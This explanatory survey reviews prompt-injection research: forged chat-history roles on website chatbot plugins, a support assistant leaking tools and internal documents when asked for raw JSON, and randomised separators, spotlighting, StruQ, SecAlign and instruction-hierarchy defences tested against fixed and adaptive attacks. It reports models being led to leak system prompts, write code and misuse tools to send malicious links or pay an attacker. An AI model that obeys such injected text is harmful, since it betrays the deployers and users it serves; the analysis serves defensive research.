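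The game showed players every attack on their own accounts, and they reused the successful ones against other players. An attack that works against many differently written prompts can't depend on the exact layout of any one of them. Toyer and colleagues also looked for real applications on which to try the more elaborate attacks, but they could usually override the system prompts with little effort. These results date from 2023, when cruder methods worked so well that attackers had less reason to study the layout.

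### Website chatbots that share a layout

An attacker may not need to probe a product if thousands of others are built the same way. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that small businesses and other organisations use to add chatbots to their websites. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024 and 17,474 in one from April 2025. They recognised each plugin by markers in the page's code, which any visitor can read.

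When a visitor sends a message, the plugin adds the site owner's system prompt, the conversation so far and often some text from the website, and sends it all to a commercial language model. Eight of the plugins store the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. These plugins do not check whether the visitor has changed it. All eight accept forged assistant messages, and seven also accept forged system messages. About 8,000 of the sites used one of the eight.

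With this flaw, an attacker does not need to imitate a role marker. The attacker only has to label a message as coming from the system, and the software that applies the chat template adds the genuine markers. The tokenizer fix that Zhan and colleagues tested would not help, because the forged message contains no markers to neutralise.

Kaya and colleagues used the flaw to try to collect system prompts from 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the prompt worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. In total, they obtained prompts from 219 sites, or 73%.

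They had no originals to compare these with, and counted a reply as a system prompt if at least three of its sentences looked like instructions to a chatbot. A model could have invented such sentences. However, 76% of the extracted prompts were minor variations on default templates from the plugin or other sources, which makes it more likely that most of them were real. Extraction therefore often gave the attacker little new information, since other users of the plugin can already read its default text.

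Other parts of the plugin's structure were visible without chatting with the chatbot. The page's code listed the tools that the site owner had switched on, and the network traffic showed what the chatbot sent to each tool and what came back. An attacker who wanted to misuse a tool could learn its name and arguments from the code and traffic.

### What a forged role adds

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of forged messages on a copy of such a chatbot, set up to sell water bottles. They tested 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried to extract the system prompt, to make the sales assistant write computer code, and to make it send a malicious link to a company's general Slack channel using a tool meant for routine notifications.

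They gave the chatbot three system prompts, based on those they had collected. The basic prompt told it to be a helpful sales agent, the strict one also told it to refuse unrelated tasks, and the third specifically prohibited coding. They placed the attacker's instructions in a user message or a forged message, and ran every combination ten times per model. Only the five OpenAI models accepted additional system messages, so the last column covers fewer models than the others.

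| Attacker's goal | System prompt | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the prompt | Basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Extract the prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Extract the prompt | Coding prohibited | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code | Basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Coding prohibited | 0% | 15% | 24% |
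| Misuse the tool | Basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse the tool | Coding prohibited | 37% | 71% | 60% |

A stricter prompt stopped nearly all attempts to extract the prompt or obtain code through a user message, but forged messages still often succeeded. With the basic prompt, forged system messages got code from the OpenAI models in 98% of attempts, while user messages never did.

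Stricter prompts gave no protection against misuse of the tool. When the attempt came in a user message, Google's models misused the tool every time, Anthropic's about a third of the time and OpenAI's almost never.

The attacker's instructions stayed the same while the role changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of a real role boundary better than any of the attacks on live products do. The percentages are less precise than they look, because each model received the same text ten times and often gave the same result every time. The evidence therefore comes from 11 models rather than 110 independent attempts. The newest of those models date from 2025. Kaya and colleagues did not test whether an attacker who had read the system prompt did better than one who hadn't.

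The plugins also allow indirect injection. Fifteen of the 17 can copy text from the website into the chatbot's prompt without separating the owner's words from those of customers, and seven insert it as system messages. To check for this in practice, Kaya and colleagues asked the chatbots of 100 online shops about existing customer reviews, and 13 gave specific details from them. Anyone who can post a review on those 13 sites can therefore write part of the prompt, then try the chatbot to see the effect.

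In another controlled test, Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in the website text and varied how the plugin presented that text to the model. When the OpenAI models received the text as a separate system message under the basic prompt, the attack succeeded 38% of the time without a wrapper marking the text's boundaries and 8% with one. When they received it as a user message under the prompt that prohibited coding, the wrapper lowered the rate only from 36% to 30%. The developer's template can therefore make a large difference, but the test didn't measure whether keeping the wrapper secret helps.

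Kaya and colleagues reported the flaws to the plugins' developers. The most popular plugin no longer accepts forged histories. The second most popular still does, but logs a warning when it detects one.

### A support assistant that refused to talk about itself

The plugin attacks relied on a flaw in ordinary web software. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an attack that needed only the chat window. The security company Quarkslab was testing a client's support assistant before release. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and the first 129 attempts failed, including requests hidden in legitimate questions, known tricks for extracting prompts, fake debugging records and invented tool results.

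The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and asked ordinary support questions, but requested the answers as raw JSON. The first such attempt failed, and the next one, the 131st overall, returned something. After more than 200 attempts, they had learned how the assistant divided its work among several agents, which tools it had and what arguments it passed to them. They had also obtained the output of its safety classifier and documents from its knowledge base, including internal procedures for support staff.

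The testers never obtained the system prompt. This is almost the reverse of the usual extraction experiment, in which the attacker recovers the developer's instructions and little else. An attacker who knows the names of the agents and tools and the format of their messages can write more convincing forgeries, even without the instructions. But El Yadini's account concerns disclosure and does not compare forgeries written before and after the leak. The testers knew little about the real debugging records and tool results when their fake ones failed, so repeating those attempts with the correct format would have been informative.

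The assistant's replies had already revealed part of its design, because they contained identifiers in a format used by LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for building such applications. An attacker who recognises the toolkit can study its public code, much as someone attacking a website can look up a plugin it uses.

Quarkslab reproduced the attack on a fictional health insurer's assistant to protect the customer's identity. This assistant is simpler than the customer's and uses GPT-4.1 mini, because the testers did not know which model the customer used. El Yadini presents the reproduction as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

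El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The assistant had instructions to refuse questions about itself, but a request for a claim's status in JSON is not such a question, so the instructions did not block it. An output filter can detect tool calls, document metadata and classifier results in the reply, however the user phrased the request. In Quarkslab's copy, the server sends the model's reply to the user unchanged, including any such material.

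Such a filter also has to recognise altered copies of the prompt, since Zhang and colleagues got past a simple one by asking models to disguise their output. It must also cover everything the model writes. In January 2026, the security firm Praetorian described an assistant that could answer only with fixed templates, so its chat replies could not contain a system prompt. But it could also fill in forms for the user, and the testers extracted the prompt through the values it entered in the fields.

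### Companies that publish their system prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has posted those for its Claude apps in its release notes since August 2024, and xAI put Grok's on GitHub in May 2025.

When a company publishes its system prompt, any attacker can read the exact wording, including any fixed separator, without probing the product. A separator that changes with each request can stay secret, because the company publishes only the rule for creating it.

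A published prompt may also be incomplete. In May 2025, Willison pointed out that the prompts Anthropic had published for Claude 4 left out the instructions for tools such as web search. The missing instructions are the part that matters most for indirect injection, because strangers' text enters the prompt mainly through tools.

Cobalt, a company that sells security testing, argues that the risk comes from the information in a prompt rather than from the exposure itself. A prompt may contain passwords, filtering criteria or rules about who can access what. By this standard, most of the plugin users faced little risk because their prompts were close to the defaults. By the same standard, the leak of internal procedures was serious for Quarkslab's customer, even though its system prompt stayed secret.

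Anthropic's and xAI's decisions to publish their system prompts do not show whether secrecy protects against injection. Both companies have released new models since then, so a change in the number of successful attacks would not reveal the effect of publication alone. A company whose models resist injection well also has less reason to worry about publishing.

### Why successful attacks rarely show what caused them

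The targets in these studies are not a representative sample of products. Liu and colleagues chose applications that anyone could use without joining a waiting list. Kaya and colleagues ran their extractions on a single plugin, partly because its design suited automated testing. In Tensor Trust, the leading players kept reusing attacks against weakly defended accounts until the game restricted what they could send to lower-ranked players. Security firms have more reason to write about a test that found something than one that didn't. The figures of 86% for applications that HouYi compromised and 73% for plugin sites that revealed a prompt are therefore poor estimates of the risk to an average product.

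Probing can also help an attacker who never identifies the format. Someone who sends 130 messages has 130 chances to succeed by luck and can keep whatever works, as Deng and colleagues' automated search did.

A researcher could separate these effects by letting attackers study two applications with different layouts and then swapping the finished attacks. If an attack works just as well on the other application, its success does not depend on the layout the attacker inferred. Chang and colleagues made such a swap with chat templates, but neither HouYi's trials nor Quarkslab's test included one for application templates.

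## Tests of defences that change the layout on every request

Changing the separators on every request can only stop attacks that depend on knowing them. A fair test of a defence such as Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, by Wang and colleagues, must therefore include such attacks, but most published tests don't.

### How Polymorphic Prompt Assembling works

The developer supplies a list of separator pairs and a list of system prompts, each with gaps where the separators belong. For every request, the program takes five steps:

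1. It picks a separator pair at random.
2. It places the user's text between the opening and closing separators.
3. It picks a system prompt at random.
4. It fills the gaps in that prompt with the chosen separators, so the prompt tells the model where the user's text begins and ends.
5. It joins the prompt and the wrapped text and sends the result to the model.

Adding this defence to an existing agent takes two lines of code. Assembling the prompt takes 0.06 milliseconds per request, whereas defences that first pass the user's text through another model take 30 to 500 milliseconds.

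Wang and colleagues developed their separators from 100 hand-made ones, which included plain brackets, repeated symbols, labelled markers and combinations of words and emojis. They picked the 20 strongest attacks in their collection, had a GPT model write variants, and measured how often these got past each separator. They discarded any separator that let through more than 20%, which left 20 separators. A language model then altered these to make new candidates, and the researchers repeated the test over several rounds. None of the final 84 separators let through more than 10% of the attacks.

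Separators of ten or more characters consistently did better than shorter ones, and long repeated patterns better than single symbols. Labels such as BEGIN also helped. Length mattered more than the choice of symbol, except that no emoji separator brought the attack success rate below 10%, possibly because the model treated emojis as decoration.

These features make a boundary easier to notice but not harder to guess. A row of symbols around the word BEGIN is among the first things an attacker would try. In the *StruQ* tests, near-copies of a model's real delimiters worked almost as well as exact copies. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of separators like these, but if it is, an attacker may need to know only their general style.

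### What the original tests measured

For the main test, Wang and colleagues collected 100 attack texts of each of twelve kinds and sent every text five times, for 6,000 attempts per model. The agent's task was to summarise what the user sent. Another language model judged whether each reply followed the attacker's instruction. The table gives the overall success rates and those for seven of the twelve kinds.

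| Kind of attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve kinds | 1.83% | 1.92% | 4.28% | 8.17% |
| Role playing | 3.4% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 33.4% |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 2.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 25.2% |
| Several techniques combined | 3.2% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 12.8% |
| Fake completion of the task | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Disguised text | 2.4% | 0.8% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
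| Payload splitting | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Escape characters | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The most successful attacks had little to do with separators. Role playing, which persuades the model to adopt a character without restrictions, worked a third of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. On the two GPT models, fake completion worked best. Willison had used it in 2023 to get around delimiters without typing any. Escape characters, which are meant to change how the model reads the structure of the text, almost never worked.

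The wording of the system prompt mattered much more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested five wordings on GPT-3.5 with the same list of separators. The best one let through 21% of attacks. It said where the user's text was, told the model to ignore any instructions there, and asked for a summary in capital letters. A prompt written as numbered processing rules let through 25%. Two shorter prompts that did little more than name the separators and tell the model to disregard commands let through about 46% each. The worst prompt, a string of terse orders about a "valid input zone", let through 312 of 330 attacks (95%). They recommend putting critical instructions in capitals, but the worst prompt was mostly in capitals, so other features of the wording must matter more.

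The main test used the best wording, yet attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 1.83% of the time in that test and 21% in the wording test. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The main test used only the best separators, and the wording test may have used tougher attacks. The measured attack success rate for the same defence on the same model can therefore differ more than tenfold between tests.

It is also impossible to say how much of the low success rate is due to the defence, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same 1,200 texts succeeded with no separators or with one fixed separator. They compare Polymorphic Prompt Assembling with commercial and open-source detectors on two public benchmarks, where it scored 97.68% (second place) and 99.40% (first place). But those benchmarks measure whether a program correctly labels a text as an attack, and Polymorphic Prompt Assembling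 doesn't label anything. Dorzhiev and Liu declined to repeat the first benchmark for this reason.

### What a random choice does to the average

No part of the original study compares random separators with a fixed separator of equal quality. With these attacks, the comparison would have been uninformative anyway. The attack texts stayed the same whichever separator the agent drew, and the model sees one request at a time, so it can't tell whether a separator is new or has been in use for a year. Suppose the attacks get past the first separator on the list at a rate of p₁, the second at p₂, and so on up to pₙ. The success rate with a random choice is then

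(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

which is just the average for the list. If a list has two separators with rates of 2% and 8%, choosing between them at random gives 5%, while always using the better one gives 2%. Against attackers who know nothing about the separators, a developer does best to find the strongest one and keep it.

The algorithm also draws the system prompt at random, which can weaken the defence. If the agent had used all five wordings equally often, about 47% of attacks would have succeeded, more than twice as many as with the best wording alone. Wang and colleagues avoided this in the main test by using only the best wording, so only the separators varied.

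A test with attackers who learn about the separators could come out differently, but Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### A new separator for every request

Dorzhiev and Liu, who had also worked on the original study in Liu's case, measured how often the original program repeats pairs of separators. Among 100 requests, they counted 46 reused pairs, and one pair came up eight times. The 84 separators are also in a public code repository. A developer could keep a private list, but an attacker could collect it from replies that leak separators. If every reply leaked its separator and the agent chose each of the 84 with equal probability, an attacker would on average have seen half the list after about 58 replies and all of it after about 420.

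Their version generates new markers for each request instead of using a list. The program feeds the current time in nanoseconds, a session identifier and a random number into SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. It keeps the first 24 characters and puts them after the word BEGIN, between two rows of equals signs. It makes the closing marker in the same way with the word END. The secrecy depends on the random number, since an outsider might guess the time or obtain the session identifier. Someone who could read all three inputs in a log could recompute the marker, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key in real deployments.

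They compared the two versions on Llama-3.3-70B with 16 fixed texts and repeated one comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the texts with the largest changes or samples.

| Attack | Model | Attempts per version | Separator from the list | New separator each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text with an urgent tone | Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| The same text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 45% | 38% |
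| "Cognitive override" | Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 9% | 0% |
| Payload splitting | Llama-3.3-70B | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| Several techniques combined | Llama-3.3-70B | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| Double character | Llama-3.3-70B | 30 | 13% | 0% |

The drop from 88% to 38% is far too large to be chance. The drop on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not statistically significant. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of that size would appear in about three tests out of ten. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the new separators help more on models that are easier to attack, but this is only a guess because the evidence comes from two models and one text.

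The results from 30 attempts are less certain than Dorzhiev and Liu imply. They give their margin of error as 9 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%, but their own formula gives about 17. The 9-point margin is roughly right for 100 attempts. The change in payload splitting is large enough to remain convincing with the wider margin. The fall from 40% to 20%, which they treat as only a hint, may be due to chance. Eight of the fourteen texts in this group, including a harmless control, never succeeded against either version, so they could not show any improvement.

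The new version did limit the damage from leaks. When a text contained imitation boundary markers, the original version repeated its own separator in 47% of replies, while the new version never did. Both versions still revealed their separators whenever a text contained a direct request for them, although the new version's separators could not be reused. Dorzhiev and Liu conclude that developers have to filter the replies to stop the disclosure itself.

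### One kind of attack, 1.6% or 87%

Payload splitting succeeded in 1.6% of attempts on Llama-3.3-70B in the original study and in 87% in the retest, which used the same model and separators from the same list. Dorzhiev and Liu do not comment on the difference.

The two figures can both be right. The first is an average over 100 texts, each sent five times, so 1.6% means eight successes in 500 attempts. The second comes from a single text. If one of the original 100 texts had worked 87% of the time, it would have produced about four of those eight successes, and the other 99 could have failed almost always. The methods also differed. The original study used its best separators and a language model as the judge, while the retest put the instructions and the user's text in separate messages, and success in the retest meant that the reply contained a set phrase.

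However, an attacker who finds the one text that works will keep using it, so the category average is almost useless for judging the risk. The same is true of disguised text. Wang and colleagues measured a 0.6% success rate for the category on Llama-3.3-70B, but a newer text of this kind, which Dorzhiev and Liu adapted from a later study, succeeded 88% of the time against the same list. A developer who relied on the overall rate of 8.17% would have been badly misled about both.

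### Unpredictability or form

Dorzhiev and Liu attribute the improvement in payload splitting to unpredictable boundaries. Their own set-up makes this unlikely, because unpredictability makes no difference to the model unless an attacker tries to predict the separator. They fixed all their attack texts in advance, so none could include a separator learned from an earlier reply. The disguised text, which produced their main result, relied on altered spelling and urgency, and no separator leaked in any of the 400 runs in that part of the study.

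The breach formula leads to the same conclusion. With 84 separators on the list, making the separator impossible to guess can lower the attack's success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points per attempt. The observed drop was 50 points, so nearly all of it must come from a lower breach probability.

The most likely cause is the form of the new markers. They are all long, clearly labelled and made of ordinary keyboard characters, the features Wang and colleagues had found to work best. The old list was mixed, and some of its markers let through up to 10% of attacks even in the original tests. The string of random characters may also help by making the marker unlike anything in normal text.

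Dorzhiev and Liu ran neither of the two simple tests that would check this. In the first, a researcher would generate one of the new markers, keep it for every request, and run the same attacks. If the success rate stayed at 38%, a well-designed fixed marker would give a developer the same protection until it leaked. A second set of attacks, each containing a marker from an earlier reply, would then show how much protection changing the marker adds.

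Making a new separator adds less than three millionths of a second to a request. On 100 harmless tasks, a language model rated the answers 5.00 out of 5 with the new separators and 4.96 with no defence. A developer therefore has little reason to reuse a separator, even if most of the measured gain comes from its form rather than from changing it each time.

### Random identifiers that software has to match

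Unpredictability mattered in one of the experiments by Choi and colleagues, for a reason that helps explain why it mattered so little elsewhere. A web agent receives a page as a list of buttons and links, each with an identifying number. An attacker who can post a review on the page can include a fake button with the same number as a real one, so that the agent clicks something the user never asked for. Choi and colleagues carried out such attacks on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, uses random identifiers, which an attacker can't copy in advance.

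The attack has to point at an element that exists, so it fails without the right identifier. But nothing outside the model looks up a separator, so a wrong one doesn't make the request fail.

Giving the fields in JSON data random names only slightly lowered the share of harmless tasks that a complete agent finished, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Deleting anything that looks like a delimiter from untrusted text stopped almost as many attacks on JSON data, but it lowered the models' accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because real data such as web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. Random names only suit data that has fields or identifiers, so they don't protect a block of plain text.

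### Spotlighting

An older family of defences marks the untrusted text more heavily and depends less on a single boundary. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions at Microsoft. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, as Wang and colleagues later did. Datamarking puts a special character between its words. Encoding converts the text into a format that a capable model can read, such as Base64. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

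The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful only if the model returned only that keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the attack worked about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt hardly changed this rate, and adding delimiters roughly halved it. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising a document and 8.0% for answering questions about one. With encoding, the rates were 0.0% and 1.8%, respectively.

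Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, but encoding did because the model made mistakes in decoding. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the strongest models, which at the time meant GPT-4. The attack was very simple, so these rates are more useful for comparing the three versions than for predicting results in a real application.

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters at all, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can forge them, and they tell developers to assume that the whole prompt has leaked. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new marker for every request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, the attacker has one chance in N^k of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. They also suggest varying where the marker appears, because an attack text without spaces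 would otherwise escape the marking. They report no test of either suggestion.

Encoding does not depend on a secret in this way. An attacker who knows that the application converts everything to Base64 may still be unable to get readable English through the conversion. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be a poor choice, since an attacker could prepare text that the cipher turns into readable English.

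The choice of marker for datamarking made little difference to the results, whereas Wang and colleagues found large differences between separators. This may be because a marker between all the words is hard to miss, whatever it looks like. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers another explanation. It describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. Tests with different settings showed that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text, which made the model less likely to act on it. That effect does not depend on secrecy, though an attacker who knew the spacing might be able to write text that avoids it.

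Hines and colleagues consider spotlighting an incomplete solution. They compare it to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the conversation, at different frequencies. The separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

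### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

All the results so far come from attack texts written before the test began. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who changed their texts in response to earlier results. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

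Two of the twelve defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change the prompt's layout to resist injection. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 cases from AgentDojo. They used an automated search that generated an attack, recorded the agent's response, and used the most promising attempts to generate better ones, up to 800 times per case. They compared this search with the benchmark's standard attack text.

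| Model | Attack | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | Standard text | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive search | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Standard text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search | 75% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Standard text | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Adaptive search | 100% | 99% | 100% |

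The search counts as successful if any of its attempts works, so its figures are not success rates per attempt, and part of the increase comes from trying more often. But it rarely needed many attempts. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 without a defence and 14 with spotlighting, so spotlighting hardly slowed the attacker.

GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception, because spotlighting did make it harder to attack, reducing the adaptive search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The standard text never worked on this model, even without a defence, so a test using only that text would have made any defence look perfect. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, and expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, since the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot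 between runs.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Without being told which defence the agent had, if any, they produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. On Grok 4, 10.9% succeeded without it and 2.7% with it. These figures cover a single combination of user's task and attacker's goal, and the participants differed widely in skill and effort, so they don't establish whether spotlighting helps or hurts on a given model.

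Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so their results provide little evidence about datamarking or encoding. They don't mention changing the delimiters between requests, but this probably wouldn't have helped much. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them, and an attack that succeeds when there are no delimiters cannot depend on copying them.

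Their results for another defence, MELON, are a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps against an attacker who adapts. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON flags it. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 95% of cases with a full description of the defence, and still succeeded in 76% without any information about the defence.

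Adding a detector in front of the prompt has similar limits. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend combining their separators with Protect AI's detector, which missed only one of the fifteen attacks in their collection. Against the adaptive search, the detector let through 90% of attacks on Gemini-2.5 Pro, and it reduced the agent's task completion rate from 74% to 39%. Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

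An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't watch the agent's reasoning or try 800 versions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, therefore tested a more limited attacker. It did not know which defence the agent had, learned only how many times each text had succeeded, and could revise the text six times. On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker got past a filter called PIGuard in 28.0% of cases, although the filter had stopped the benchmark's standard attack every time. Ma and colleagues count spotlighting with delimiters among the less effective of the ten defences they tried, even against the standard attack.

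They also found that the standard attack worked more often on an undefended GPT-4o-mini when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. It worked in 87.5% of those cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

One of their cases shows why a better boundary might not have helped. A user asked a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had added payment details that looked like part of the bill. These details didn't read as an instruction or imitate a separator or role marker. The assistant correctly treated the file as data and still paid the attacker.

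## Tests of defences that assume the attacker knows the layout

Some defences are meant to keep working after the template leaks. They use boundary markers that outsiders cannot write, train the model to rank instructions by their source, or restrict what the model can do after an injection succeeds. Many researchers who test these defences give the attacker the prompt and its format, so the results show how much protection a developer can get without keeping them secret.

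### Boundaries that an attacker cannot type

In *StruQ*, a program called the front end takes the developer's instruction and the outside text as separate inputs. It deletes anything in the outside text that spells a reserved token, and repeats this until none remains, because removing one token can join the characters around it into another. It then joins the two inputs with delimiters made of reserved tokens. An attacker who knows the exact delimiters therefore still cannot get them into the prompt.

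The model also has to learn what the delimiters mean. The researchers trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on a mix of ordinary tasks and tasks whose data contained an extra instruction that the models were meant to ignore. They then tested the models on 208 tasks whose data ended with an instruction to print a particular word.

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
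|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the best near-copy | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text that another language model wrote and revised | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Token search using the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ initially gives each reserved token the vector of the ordinary text it replaces, so ordinary tokens with similar vectors might be able to imitate it. Zhan and colleagues found that such tokens could stand in for a model's role markers. It is therefore reassuring that StruQ's near-copies, which included words picked for their similar vectors, no longer worked after training.

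The defence had little effect on performance in general tasks. A judge preferred the Llama model's answers to those of a reference model 67.6% of the time, up from 67.2% before the defence, while the Mistral model's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. But attacks adapted to each task still succeeded, and none required forging a delimiter.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this weakness to the training. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. SecAlign gives it both. If the instruction asks for a program that recognises prime numbers and the data also asks whether dinosaurs exist, the program is the good answer and a sentence about dinosaurs is the bad one. Training then minimises this loss:

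loss = −log σ(β × [r(good) − r(bad)]), where r(y) = log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from where it started. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the difference in square brackets rises from 0 to about 1.39 and the loss falls.

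Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the instruction, the format and the model's weights. Their strongest attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on undefended models and at most 8% of the time on defended ones. The defence did not make the models' general answers worse.

Those low rates depended on the attack. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that the main token search SecAlign had resisted did no better on 50 tasks than swapping tokens at random. They wrote a new search for tokens that make the model concentrate on the injected instruction and disregard the rest of the prompt. It could add 25 tokens to the injection, compared with 20 in the original tests.

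| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign | SecAlign, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | 57% |

The first three columns of percentages show results for the strongest attack that Chen and colleagues tried. With a few more tokens, the new search reached about 80%. This search needs the model's weights, so it mainly threatens open-weight models. An attacker who can only send messages to an application can't run it directly.

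### Security that stopped the agent from working

General questions were a poor test of how much this training reduces a model's usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the SecAlign method to Llama-3.3-70B and had the model carry out tasks with tools. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. A model trained with the injected instructions in SecAlign's usual position returned an empty reply.

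SecAlign's training always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. Chen and colleagues fixed this by placing about half of the injections at the beginning instead. They also used the model's own earlier answers as training examples, so that it would not learn another model's style along with the defence.

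| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web navigation, tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Token search using the weights, attack success | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because an agent that completes only 6.2% of its tasks rarely does anything for an attacker either. The rise in task completion to 84.5% is also unusual, because the undefended Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting, and the training happened to fix this. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same method lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% and task completion from 89.7% to 87.6%, which is probably a better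 guide to how the method affects task completion.

The low attack rates were measured with attack texts written in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work, and the token search succeeded in nearly half of its attempts. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows that even attacks written in advance can succeed more often if they are new. On a selection of existing cases, no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. On newly constructed cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time both with no defence and against a 70B SecAlign model. SecAlign comes as a model of its own, so this probably compares two models as well as two defences, and the equal rates don't prove that SecAlign's training had no effect.

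### Training a model to rank its instructions

An agent's prompt contains more than just one trusted instruction and one piece of data. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest and tool results lowest. OpenAI's format now uses a later version of this ranking. The ranking can be public because the protection is supposed to come from the model's training.

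Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned the ranking into an exact rule. The model starts with every possible reply and works down from the highest role. At each role, it keeps only the replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If none would be left, it ignores the conflicting instructions and keeps the set it had:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

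Here Bᵢ is the set of permitted replies after role i, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the model refuses. If the user asks for an answer in French, many permitted replies remain and the model should comply.

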